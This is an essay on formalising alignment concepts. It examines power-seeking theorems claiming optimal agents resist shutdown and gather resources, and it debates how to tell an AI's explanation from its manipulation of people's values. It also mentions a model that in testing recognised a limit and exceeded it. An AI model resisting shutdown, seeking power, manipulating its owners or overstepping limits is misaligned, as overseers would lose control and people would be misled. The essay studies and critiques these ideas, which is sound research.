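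Wentworth often recommends using no definitions in prose. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (2024), he writes that anyone who uses a definition in a non-mathematical piece is probably making a mistake, and should replace the definition with a few examples. He says this applies even more to people who aren't doing any mathematics but think that defining things makes them rigorous.

The same post shows that a definition can settle very little. A landlord says that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and that a small dog is any dog that isn't big. These definitions are like *x* = *y* − 1 and *y* = *x* + 1, which are the same equation written twice and so have infinitely many solutions. Circularity alone isn't the problem, because *x* = *y* − 1 and *y* = *x*/2 are also circular but together give *x* = −2 and *y* = −1. A tenant would learn more from hearing that a beagle is allowed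 and a Great Dane isn't.

This advice is compatible with Armstrong's, though it sounds contrary. Armstrong wanted people to say which cases an assumption covers, and a list of examples does this directly. Examples help less with cases unlike any on the list, which is why people who worry about superintelligent machines want definitions.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems of Alexander Turner and his co-authors are a well-documented case of correct mathematics that misled readers. Several writers had argued informally that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with almost any goal. This is the best-known instance of the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics replied that its supporters were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the claim in *Optimal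 Policies Tend To Seek Power* to settle what could be proved.

Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a world with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and a patient agent has a γ near 1.

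Suppose the agent starts at a fork. The first option leads to outcome A, where the agent stays forever. The second leads to a junction, where the agent chooses outcome B, C or D and stays in it forever. We don't know the reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the agent is very patient, the reward at the junction hardly matters, so the optimal policy is to go to whichever outcome has the highest reward. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the first option is optimal with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4.

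The second option loses its advantage if the agent cares only about the next step, because the agent then compares A with the junction itself, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state *s*, which they write in capitals, as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, V\*(*s*, γ) is the most the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, POWER is the reward per step the agent can expect if it starts from *s* and acts optimally. At A the agent has no choices left and gets 1/2 on average. At the junction it can take the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. So the second option leads to more POWER and is also more often optimal.

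The published theorems don't need independent draws. Any four rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on A and favour the first option, and the other 18 favour the second. In the paper, "most reward functions" means most reassignments of this kind. The theorems require that the states one option leads to include, after relabelling, a copy of the states the other leads to. If this and some further conditions hold, at least as many reassignments favour the option with more possibilities as favour the other.

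The model represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, like A. If staying on lets a patient agent reach many other lasting outcomes, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. The paper's example is Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so survival is usually optimal even for reward functions very different from the game's own score.

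An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment where one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. One critic offered a simpler case, a car on a one-way street. Staying put keeps every later position available, but most reward functions make it optimal to drive on, because the best position is probably further ahead. The critic mainly complained that readers had to absorb about 20 definitions, each building on others, to learn what the theorems proved, and that informal summaries made the theorems sound more impressive than they were.

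### From reward functions to trained systems

Some of the stronger claims were in the paper itself. In its closing discussion, Turner and colleagues suggested that an agent maximising its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could, and conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. One researcher reported often referring people at DeepMind to the paper when explaining why AI systems might seek power, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal essays. Readers could easily come away believing that mathematicians had proved that most AI systems would resist shutdown.

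This doesn't follow, for several reasons. One is that the theorems describe optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised this objection in an early exchange with Turner. He said that the optimal human, judged by reproductive success, would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, and that we can learn nothing about actual humans from that. Turner answered that physicists start by treating a cow as a sphere and then add the details that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications don't approximate the real thing at all. He imagined a modeller who could only describe a spherical cow by making it infinitely heavy, so that what looked like the cow rolling downhill was really the hill falling into a black hole.

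Turner also argued that a capable agent didn't need to be optimal to notice that it could achieve most goals better if it wasn't shut down. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening in a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. This is a reasonable argument about an agent that plans towards a goal. Ngo also doubted whether training would produce such an agent. Neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to pursue consequences, in which case they could score well on almost any reward function without learning the goals the theorems describe.

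The theorems also count reward functions, whereas a trained system's behaviour depends on what it learned. During training, reward determines how the system changes after each attempt, but the system needn't end up wanting reward or whatever the designers were rewarding. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A count of reward functions therefore can't be treated as a count of the goals that systems will have. This isn't reassuring in itself, since a system might learn a worse goal than the one its designers rewarded.

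Even if "most" is read as a count of reward functions, it tells us little about the ones people will use. One commenter imagined a game in which the agent can stop at any step up to the millionth, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at exactly one step. At step 436, one reward function makes stopping best and 999,564 make continuing best. A designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward stopping there, and the theorems give no reason to expect difficulty. The paper acknowledges this problem in a footnote, which says that some reassignments may be more likely than others. Its discussion adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

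### Turner's second thoughts

Turner came to agree with his critics on the main point. He wrote in a note added to his earlier exchange with Ngo that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been "a serious error" which made his work much less impactful. He also wrote that the paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system optimises. He added disclaimers to the paper.

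He still liked the paper, was proud of it and thought it was well written within its scope. He found the theorems interesting as results about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not as results about the policies that are optimal for a reward function.

In the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) moved away from optimality. They considered many ways of making decisions and found that the key property was retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the goal, redirects the choice. At the fork, for example, an agent that always sought the outcome with the *lowest* reward would also take the second option in three cases out of four, because each outcome is equally likely to be the worst. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and doesn't require the agent to achieve a high reward. Turner thought this version had a better chance of applying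 to real systems, but he hesitated to share it because he felt it would encourage worries about "utility maximization" that he had come to see as subtly misguided.

The case fits Shimi's warning only partly, because Turner's definition of POWER wasn't hasty. Turner and his coauthors checked it against intuitive examples, compared it with an older measure and later dropped the assumption of independent rewards. But they didn't look closely enough at "reward", a standard term taken from machine learning. Trying the definitions on a trained neural network, as one of Wentworth's three very different uses, might have exposed the problem earlier.

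### What philosophers have made of the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examined the theorems. He points out that an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise than that power is useful. It needs the premise that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. A theorem about avoiding shutdown mostly helps at a later step, by suggesting that a system already determined to disempower people would be hard to switch off.

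Thorstad's second objection uses the theorems' own method of counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If we replace outcome A in the example with nine such states, the first option leads to nine of the twelve possible outcomes and becomes optimal in three cases out of four. Either AI systems would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or they would treat its states as one because they are so alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it no longer relies on the count of states.

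A defender could say that the real world has differences that matter to many goals, while in Dreamland only the sheep differ. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what AI systems will care about, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need so few such assumptions.

His third objection is that we can learn little about any particular agent by counting reassignments of values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but a small accident of upbringing could hardly have given him those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done increases the number of bad reassignments without making him more dangerous. He thinks the same holds for an intelligent system with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

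This last step is less secure. Thorstad supports his optimism about language models partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act, since in testing GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised a limit and exceeded it anyway. Thorstad shows that the theorems don't establish the danger, but he doesn't show that training will prevent it.

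Other recent work is more sympathetic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, using a decision-theoretic framework more general than the one in the theorems. It concludes that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. It doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are now possible, including small simulated grid worlds. But it leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and cites Turner's own view of reward as a reason for caution.

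### Suggestive names

Turner later blamed part of the field's confusion on its vocabulary. He revived a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "understand" and "goal". Naming a loop "understand" may convince the programmer that the program understands something, even though the name doesn't give it that ability. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to persuade someone that it carried out some part of understanding.

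Turner's list of words to beware of includes "reward", "agent", "optimal" and his own "power-seeking". He objects that "reward" suggests something the system wants, when he thinks it often works more like a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the system. He accepts that people need some of these terms to communicate, but recommends replacing them in private thought with longer, duller phrases. He is also wary of "deconfusion" when people take it up because they fear "goal-directed optimizers" but aren't sure what these are. He finds it odd to worry about something before knowing what it is.

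The names mathematicians give to concepts can also mislead in smaller ways. In *Math That Clicks*, written before he changed his mind, Turner gave "contraction" as an example of a good name because contractions bring points closer together. A commenter objected that the definition also requires a single factor below 1, with every distance shrinking to at most that fraction of its length. If a function shrinks one gap to 0.9 of its length, the next to 0.99, the next to 0.999 and so on, it brings the points closer but isn't a contraction, and the main theorem about contractions can fail for it. Turner conceded that the name captured only part of the definition.

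The same post's check is whether a reader can recover the concept from the mathematics. This is much like McDermott's check, because the reader sees the formula without its suggestive notation. POWER does fairly well if the concept is the ability to achieve a range of goals, because the formula averages the best results an agent can get. But the reader would find nothing in the formula about taking control away from other people, which is what most people fear when they hear that an AI might seek power.

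## Whether human values can be defined apart from the means of serving them

Besides how to word assumptions, Krueger and Armstrong disagreed about whether defining what people want can be separated from building something that acts on the definition. Krueger thought the two jobs were mostly separate, so a researcher could assume the first was done and work on the second. On that view, "assume we have a definition of human values" is a fair premise if it is worded carefully. Armstrong thought the jobs overlapped. If Armstrong was right, careful wording can't make the premise harmless, because any definition clear enough to work with already contains part of the solution to the second job.

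### Krueger's trusted decision process

Krueger saw debate and similar methods as ways to quickly answer a question that would take very long to answer directly. That view only makes sense if there is a slower source of answers that everyone accepts as correct, called the trusted decision process. His example was a single person who can deliberate for as long as they like, which he considered a reasonable place to start but not a perfect target for alignment. Another candidate, HCH, is an imagined hierarchy in which a person can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

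The AI helpers then have to reach in seconds the same decisions that the trusted process would take billions of years to reach. Someone who prefers the hierarchy to the lone deliberator can substitute the hierarchy and still ask whether the helpers approximate it well and safely. Krueger therefore thought that how to define human values was mostly irrelevant to his point.

He worried that nobody seemed able to check the approximation. Researchers can train and test a system on questions that the trusted process settles quickly, but they can only hope that it also gets the slow ones right. He had called the session to look for experiments that would justify more confidence.

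Krueger illustrated the problem with two copies of himself. Copy A makes a decision with AI helpers, copy B makes the same decision alone, and they reach different answers. He was more inclined to trust B, because the helpers might have influenced A in undesirable ways.

His preference is a sensible default, since B may be wrong but nobody has steered B into a mistake. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the helpers did harm, because the trusted process is B with unlimited time and the test can only give B an afternoon. If the helpers pointed out a contract clause that both copies had missed, A's answer is probably the one B would have reached with more time, but if they flattered A, it probably isn't.

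### The secret state and the hash function

One commenter doubted that helpers could always approximate unlimited deliberation, and described a person for whom they couldn't. This person's brain contains a secret state and a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. The person can use both but can't inspect either. Each time they receive an input, the function scrambles it together with the secret state. Half of the result becomes the new secret state, and the person reports the other half.

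In a toy version with small numbers, the secret state is 37 and the input is 52. The brain joins them into 3752 and scrambles that into 8119. It keeps 81 as the new secret state, and the person says "19". If 19 is the next input, the brain scrambles 8119 into 2604, keeps 26, and the person says "04". Now someone asks what the person will say after a million rounds, starting from 52.

With unlimited deliberation, the person can easily answer the question by going through the million rounds. The helpers have only the numbers the person has been given and has said, which are 52, 19 and 04 so far. They can't predict the next number without the secret state and the scrambling rule, which the person can't tell them. The commenter argued that no amount of training would produce a machine that imitates a real hash function. The function was meant to stand for human philosophical deliberation, and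 the secret state for whatever in our brains feeds into that deliberation and changes as it goes on.

Krueger replied that in most of these schemes the human is like a chief executive with AI advisers, and can ignore their advice and decide alone. He concluded that a person with helpers should do at least as well as the same person without them, given the same time. He accepted that the scheme might fall short if it had less time than the deliberator, because some problems may not split into parts that helpers can work on in parallel. The commenter thought the objection held even if the scheme had unlimited time. Krueger said that he either misunderstood this or disagreed, and the exchange ended there.

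Krueger's reply works for a real person with unlimited time, who can dismiss the helpers and go through the million rounds. But the scheme was meant to get the answer in seconds, and someone who ignores the helpers for a few seconds gets only a few seconds of unaided thought. The reply also doesn't cover schemes that train a machine to stand in for the person, since the machine wouldn't contain the hash function. The commenter had mentioned this difficulty at the start.

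Nobody has shown that human deliberation is much like a hash function. People explain their philosophical reasoning to one another, and often predict one another's conclusions. But the example shows that assuming a decision process gives correct answers isn't enough to establish whether it can be approximated. The same commenter had earlier made the general point that if we treat the process as a black box, then however we test the helpers, we can conclude only that the test didn't include any questions they would get wrong.

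The example supports Armstrong less than it may seem to. It defines every digit of the right answer, and the definition doesn't depend on how anyone tries to compute it. Defining the answer is therefore entirely separate from computing it, even though computing it is impossible.

### The line between explaining and manipulating

Armstrong objected that the definition isn't complete until it covers what the helpers may do to the person. In 2015, before his exchange with Krueger, he had pointed out a related problem, the conflict between learning new values and following the ones an agent already has. Suppose a household robot currently values tidiness but will adopt whatever values its owner announces next week. A future version that valued comfort would leave cushions on the floor, which the present version counts as bad. The present version therefore has a reason to persuade its owner to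 announce tidiness. Armstrong also described an "indifferent" agent that avoids this conflict.

Making an AI indifferent to its own future values removes only one motive for influencing people's minds. In the follow-up post *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong argued that almost any AI would have others. It might need people to do something for it, or its goal might include their state of mind. Even a friendly AI would want people to be happy rather than miserable, so it would have some reason to influence their minds directly.

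A rule that forbids manipulation but allows explanation has to state the difference between them, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. Even a perfectly well-meaning AI explaining something important to someone less intelligent will simplify, leave out details (some of them arguably relevant), and emphasise whatever helps the listener follow. A clever manipulator does the same things. Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't help much, because a speaker can mislead people with true statements, or even with the whole truth in a carefully chosen order.

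He concluded that the only difference seemed to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. Understanding is hard to measure, though. An AI rewarded for producing it would also be aiming at a particular state of mind in its listener, which is uncomfortably close to what we were trying to forbid.

A commenter objected that by this standard every teacher manipulates their students, yet teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He thought greater understanding tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He welcomed those changes, but could see why people with different values wouldn't. The commenter suggested defining good explanation and permitting only that, much as security engineers prefer a list of allowed programs to a list of banned ones.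 Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that explanation *without manipulation* could be.

### Better informed and worse off

Krueger thought that improving someone's understanding wasn't enough to rule out manipulation, and he gave a counterexample. Someone can play one of two slot machines. They believe that the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, but the first actually pays 1/2 and the second 2/3. They overestimate both machines but rank them correctly, so they play the second.

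Now an informant shows them a long record of real payouts from the second machine only. Their estimate for it falls towards the correct value, 2/3. They still believe that the first machine pays 1, so they switch to it and lose 1/6 per play on average. Everything the informant showed them was true, and their beliefs are now more accurate. Krueger would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

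This doesn't take much information. If the player gives their original belief the same weight as one observed payout, three payouts averaging 2/3 lower their estimate for the second machine to (2 + 3 × 2/3)/4 = 1, level with the first. A fourth payout that keeps the same average lowers it to about 0.93, and they switch. If they kept playing, they would soon discover the mistake, because the first machine would also pay less than they expected. The trick does lasting damage when the choice is hard to reverse, as a decision about what a superintelligent machine should pursue would be.

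Another proposal was to judge information by how much it helps the person who receives it. Krueger objected that telling someone a true fact that only makes them sadder doesn't seem like manipulation. He also pointed out that a person deciding whether to look something up never expects the information to leave them worse off, but an informant who knows more can see that it will.

Other tests fail for different reasons. An AI that may influence people's values only in ways they will endorse in hindsight can meet that condition by brainwashing them. An AI that must leave people's values as they would have been without it couldn't discuss the history of philosophy with anyone who might learn from the discussion, and perhaps couldn't defend people against manipulation by somebody else.

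Philosophers often define manipulation by what the manipulator intends. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, Robert Noggle thinks manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. This fits Krueger's remark about doing it on purpose, but when an AI is involved, the intention may be missing or hard to identify. Yet a definition that leaves out intention counts too many things as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the ex-partner he used to drink with and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has hardly manipulated him.

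### Whether a definition exists in principle

Krueger had asked Armstrong whether it was reasonable to assume, within a discussion, that there is in principle some non-terrible way to specify manipulation. After reading the follow-up, he still thought the assumption was reasonable. He claimed only that such a specification plausibly exists, which is his default view of every human concept. He also found it plausible that no such specification exists, that it is too complex for anyone to grasp, or that the word covers several conflicting ideas. But he thought Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts fail, and that it would be hard to argue convincingly that no attempt could succeed.

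A later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, does argue for something close to that. It looks for the intuition behind our distinction between guiding people and manipulating them, with the aim of building it into an AI, and concludes that the distinction as we draw it is deeply incoherent and tied to scientifically inaccurate ideas about free will. If that is correct, no definition can be faithful to the concept as people use it, though someone could still invent a workable replacement.

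Krueger was right that repeated failures to define manipulation don't prove it can't be defined. The definition of a limit in calculus also came after many unsatisfactory attempts. But his assumption that a definition exists is too weak for his purpose. An experimenter comparing copies A and B has to decide whether the helpers informed or manipulated A, and can't do so without knowing the definition. The assumption would help more in a theoretical argument that works for any reasonable definition of manipulation.

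Armstrong thought the two problems could be partly separated. He saw no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but thought we could distinguish extreme manipulation from explanation and might ban particular practices. He also thought an AI whose values were already close to ours would need to manipulate us less. He agreed with a commenter who suggested starting from an imprecise model of what people approve of, adding that such concepts "don't need full human values to be defined".

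This gives Krueger a workable version of his experiment. Researchers could agree in advance on a few practices that nearly everyone counts as manipulation, such as threats and invented evidence, and measure how often the helpers use them. They would then test the implementation with only a small part of the definition of human values and leave the rest open. The experiment would not measure subtler influence, where a very capable helper would have the most opportunity to sway people.

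Armstrong drew the same conclusion about low-impact AI, which is supposed to do useful work without changing the world much. He argued that for anything an AI does, we can invent a utility function that counts exactly that act as the worst and most drastic thing possible, so we need some of our own values to say which changes count. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning no AI could ever be friendly, and thought a broad set of simple functions would be enough, such as one that rewards the AI for remaining switched on. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, people draw on their values when they decide which functions are reasonable. The commenter had a point about the contrived function but didn't show that people can choose reasonable ones without relying on their values.

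### What behaviour leaves open

Value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, may not avoid the need for a written definition. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine what someone values, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

Suppose, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy do in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), that an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Let R be a reward function that gives vegetables 1 and ice cream 0. Here are three explanations of her choice:

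- Alice is rational and her values are R, so she picks the option with the higher score.
- Alice is anti-rational and her values are −R. She really prefers ice cream, which scores 0 to the vegetables' −1, but she always picks the worse option.
- Alice has no preferences and a fixed habit of picking vegetables.

All three predict the choice perfectly. An assistant that accepts the first will serve vegetables, one that accepts the second will serve ice cream, and one that accepts the third has no reason to serve either.

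Watching Alice for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations fit everything she could ever do. Let π be her policy, a record of what she would do in every situation. An explanation is a pair (*p*, R), where R is her values and the planner *p* is a rule that turns values into behaviour. The explanation fits if *p*(R) = π. To build a rational explanation for any policy, let R give 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational explanation uses −R, and the third uses a planner that outputs π whatever the values are.

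Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, and one measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that writes a theory out. Write K for that length. Suppose (*p*, R) is the true account of Alice, with her real values and her real mistakes. Anyone who has it can compute her behaviour by running *p* on R, which takes only a short extra instruction, so

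K(π) ≤ K(*p*, R) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant that doesn't depend on how complicated Alice is. Going the other way, a short instruction turns π into any of the three explanations above, so each of them has a length of at most K(π) + *c*′. Combining the two, each is at most *c* + *c*′ longer than the truth. It may well be a good deal shorter, since the true account also has to record which of her actions were mistakes, and π doesn't contain that.

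One commenter noticed that the result applies to any system when we can see only its behaviour. For example, the behaviour of a program that labels pictures of cats is consistent with a mind that wants a flourishing human life and wrongly believes that saying "cat" at the right moments is the way to get one.

We don't start from nothing when we infer people's goals. In *Alignment Newsletter #38*, Shah observes that people seem good at working out one another's goals, probably because they assume that others plan much as they do. A machine might be able to do the same, but Shah doubts this would be enough for long-term optimisation, since people have very different ideas of how the future should go.

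Asking Alice which explanation is right won't settle the question by itself, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Alice would presumably answer wrongly. It isn't obvious that a brain scan would settle it either. Petersen lists determining a system's values from its physical or computational structure as a separate problem. We have to add some assumption about how people err, because no amount of data will supply one.

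That supports Armstrong's position. Defining human values as "whatever best explains human behaviour" is incomplete, because whether Alice gets vegetables or ice cream depends on the choice of planner. That choice is therefore part of what "human values" means, even though it looks like a technical detail of the learning method.

The theorem doesn't apply to Krueger's trusted process, because a helper that only has to reproduce the deliberator's decisions doesn't need to sort them into values and mistakes. But the helper will reproduce the mistakes too, so the proposal depends on whether unlimited deliberation removes them.

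### How much an error in the human model matters

If some assumption about human error is unavoidable, researchers will want to know how accurate it has to be. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* calls value learning quite fragile to mistakes in the model of the human, but some mistakes are much more harmful than others.

Many reward-learning methods assume that the more a person values one option over another, the more often they choose it. On the usual logistic curve, if Alice values vegetables 1 unit more than ice cream, she picks them about 73 per cent of the time. A learner that misjudges how erratic her choices are will get the size of her preference wrong but not its direction. Suppose, though, that seeing ice cream adds a temptation worth 1.5 units, and she regrets giving in to it afterwards. She then picks ice cream about 62 per cent of the time. A learner that doesn't account for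 the temptation will infer that she prefers ice cream, and more data will only strengthen that mistaken inference.

In a single choice, though, a small pull does little damage. A pull of 0.1 can reverse only preferences smaller than 0.1, so Alice loses less than 0.1 when the assistant chooses wrongly. Marklund and colleagues show that a small error can do far more harm when one choice leads to another.

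An assistant can mistake Alice's means for her ends even if she makes no systematic mistakes. If she chooses vegetables because she enjoys them, they are an end, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only to be healthy, they are a means, and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. A standard method of reward learning assumes that people compare the paths they are shown only by the rewards collected along them. If people also consider where each path leads, the method attributes later benefits to the point where the path stops.

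The example has three states: work, an airport and a holiday. A day at work is worth 0, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 100. Each day at work carries a 1 in 98 chance of leaving for the airport. From there the traveller can either stay or go on holiday, which lasts one day before the return to work. Someone who always travels on when they can takes 100 days on average to complete the cycle and earns 99, or 0.99 a day. The worst choice is to stay at the airport for ever, which earns −1 a day.

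Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner will learn each state's long-run value as if it were the state's reward, if it is given unlimited comparisons between single steps and those comparisons link all the states. In this example, it scores work at 0, the airport at about 97 and the holiday at about 99. The airport scores nearly as high as the holiday because anyone there is only a day from a holiday. A machine maximising those scores takes its owner to the airport and keeps them there.

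Partial confusion is enough to cause this. If the learned scores are 97.9 per cent true reward and 2.1 per cent long-run value, staying at the airport scores about 1.06 a day and travelling on about 1.01, so the machine still chooses the airport. Wentworth's bound on the loss from an inaccurate proxy holds, since no score is wrong by more than about 2.1 and the owner loses about 2 a day. But the most anyone can earn here is 0.99 a day, so an error of that size is large, even though it looks small compared with a holiday worth 100.

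Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding the means can do harm in some environments, though one might expect it to be harmless, or even useful, because it encourages the machine to do things the way a person would. They expect trouble where the best states can't be visited often, but a state that is useful for reaching others and unpleasant in itself can be. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

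The paper assumes that a person has a reward function expressing their ultimate goals, without explaining what makes that function the right one. In effect, like Krueger, it assumes the definition exists and tests whether a particular method recovers it. The assumption is fair here because the method fails even for someone with fixed, definite goals and correct beliefs about how to reach them, which gives us little reason to trust it with real people. If the method had succeeded, we would still have had to consider what the model leaves out, such as a machine that changes its owner's preferences by persuading them to enjoy airports.

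## How informal ideas have become rigorous

People on every side of this disagreement appeal to the history of mathematics and logic. Advocates of mathematical definitions cite Turing and Shannon, and people who warn against formalising too early can cite ideas that worked for generations before anyone made them rigorous. These episodes went differently and don't all support the same advice.

### Carnap's four requirements

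The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a standard for judging such episodes. He used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, and he thought a good explication had to meet four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place, and it should be exact, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept lets people state many general laws or theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity comes last and is used to choose among candidates that already meet the other requirements.

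Carnap's example was "fish". People once used the word for anything that lived in the sea and swam, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with one that excludes whales. The new concept is less similar to the old one but much more fruitful, because far more can be said about all the animals it covers. How much similarity to give up depends on the purpose. For example, a New York jury in 1818 counted whale oil as fish oil because it was deciding whether a merchant owed an inspection fee.

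Carnap wanted people to say informally which use of a concept they meant before making it exact. Someone explicating "true", for example, should first say whether they mean "true" as in true statements or as in true friends. This step is close to Armstrong's advice and doesn't need mathematics.

Carnap thought an explication could only be more or less satisfactory, not correct or incorrect, because the old concept is too vague to settle the matter. Wentworth's search for true names is more ambitious. Computation and logic provide the best evidence that people can sometimes do better than Carnap expected.

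### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s logicians wanted to know whether any method could decide, for every statement of basic logic, whether it was provable. Someone could show that such a method existed by producing one that worked, without defining "method". But proving that none existed would require a definition, because the claim would cover every possible method, including those nobody had thought of.

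Mathematicians had an informal idea of an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person can carry out, and that gives the result in a finite number of steps if the person makes no mistakes. Long division is an example.

By 1935 this idea had two candidate mathematical definitions. Alonzo Church had a system of rules for rewriting expressions, called the lambda calculus, and Kurt Gödel had a way of defining functions by systems of equations. Church and his student Stephen Kleene found that the two defined the same functions. Church proposed that these were all the functions anyone could calculate by an effective method. Gödel had called an earlier version of the proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, and the agreement between the definitions didn't convince him.

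He had reason to be cautious. An earlier class of functions, now called primitive recursive, had covered all the usual functions of arithmetic. Then Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a clerk could calculate by following simple rules but that grew too fast to belong to the class. Even if two definitions agree with each other and fit every familiar example, both may still leave out the same calculable functions.

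Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from the person doing the calculation. He imagined a clerk working with a pencil on squared paper, and asked what limits there were on what the clerk could do at each step:

- The clerk uses a finite number of different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart.
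- The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so a careful clerk ticks off the digits.
- The clerk has a finite number of relevant states of mind, because otherwise some of these would also be too alike to tell apart.
- In one step, the clerk can change one symbol or look at squares a limited distance away. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine what happens next.

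A clerk with these limits follows a finite table, with one row for each combination of symbols and state of mind. A short table is enough to add 1 to a binary number. The clerk starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to 0. At the first 0 or blank square, the clerk writes 1 and stops. Applied to 1011, this changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which gives 1100.

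Turing had a way to avoid the term "state of mind", which may sound too vague for a proof. The clerk could stop work at any point and leave a note explaining how to continue. Someone else could then continue from the note, so the note can replace the state of mind.

Turing then proved that no table solves the logicians' problem. If every effective method has a table, then no effective method solves it. He also showed that his machines could calculate the same functions as Church's system. Church had reached the same negative answer shortly before, but he acknowledged that Turing's definition made the link with the informal idea immediately evident, and the definition convinced Gödel too.

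The new argument was persuasive because people could examine each limit separately. Anyone who doubted the definition had to name something a clerk could do that broke one of the limits. Gödel later tried, suggesting that a mathematician's mind keeps developing and so might not be restricted to a finite number of states. But his objection is about mathematicians in general and has little force against a clerk following instructions.

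Turing's success also depended on choosing a narrow concept. He defined what a clerk could work out by following rules, given unlimited paper and time. He didn't define thinking, or even practical computation, since his definition includes calculations that would take a billion years. A secret hidden by a hash function is therefore computable in Turing's sense, although nobody can find it in practice.

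### Squeezing a concept between two others

Georg Kreisel found an argument that can show that an informal concept and a formal one cover exactly the same cases. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the argument to a paper he published in 1967 and reports that it still has a role in debates about logical validity.

A formula is valid, in the sense Kreisel had in mind, if it is true whatever we take it to be about. "If everything is F, then something is F" is true whether we are talking about numbers and F means "is even", or about dogs and F means "barks", as long as there is at least one thing to talk about. Logic textbooks make this exact by requiring the things under discussion to form a set. But mathematicians sometimes talk about all sets at once, and there are too many sets to form a set. So a formula might be true of every set of things but false of all the sets together,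 and the textbook definition would then wrongly count it as valid.

Kreisel showed in three steps that this can't happen in first-order logic, the basic logic that Turing's problem concerned:

- If the standard rules prove a formula, then it is valid, because the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the formula is about.
- If a formula is valid, then it is true of every set of things, because sets are among the things it could be about.
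- If a formula is true of every set of things, then the standard rules prove it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930.

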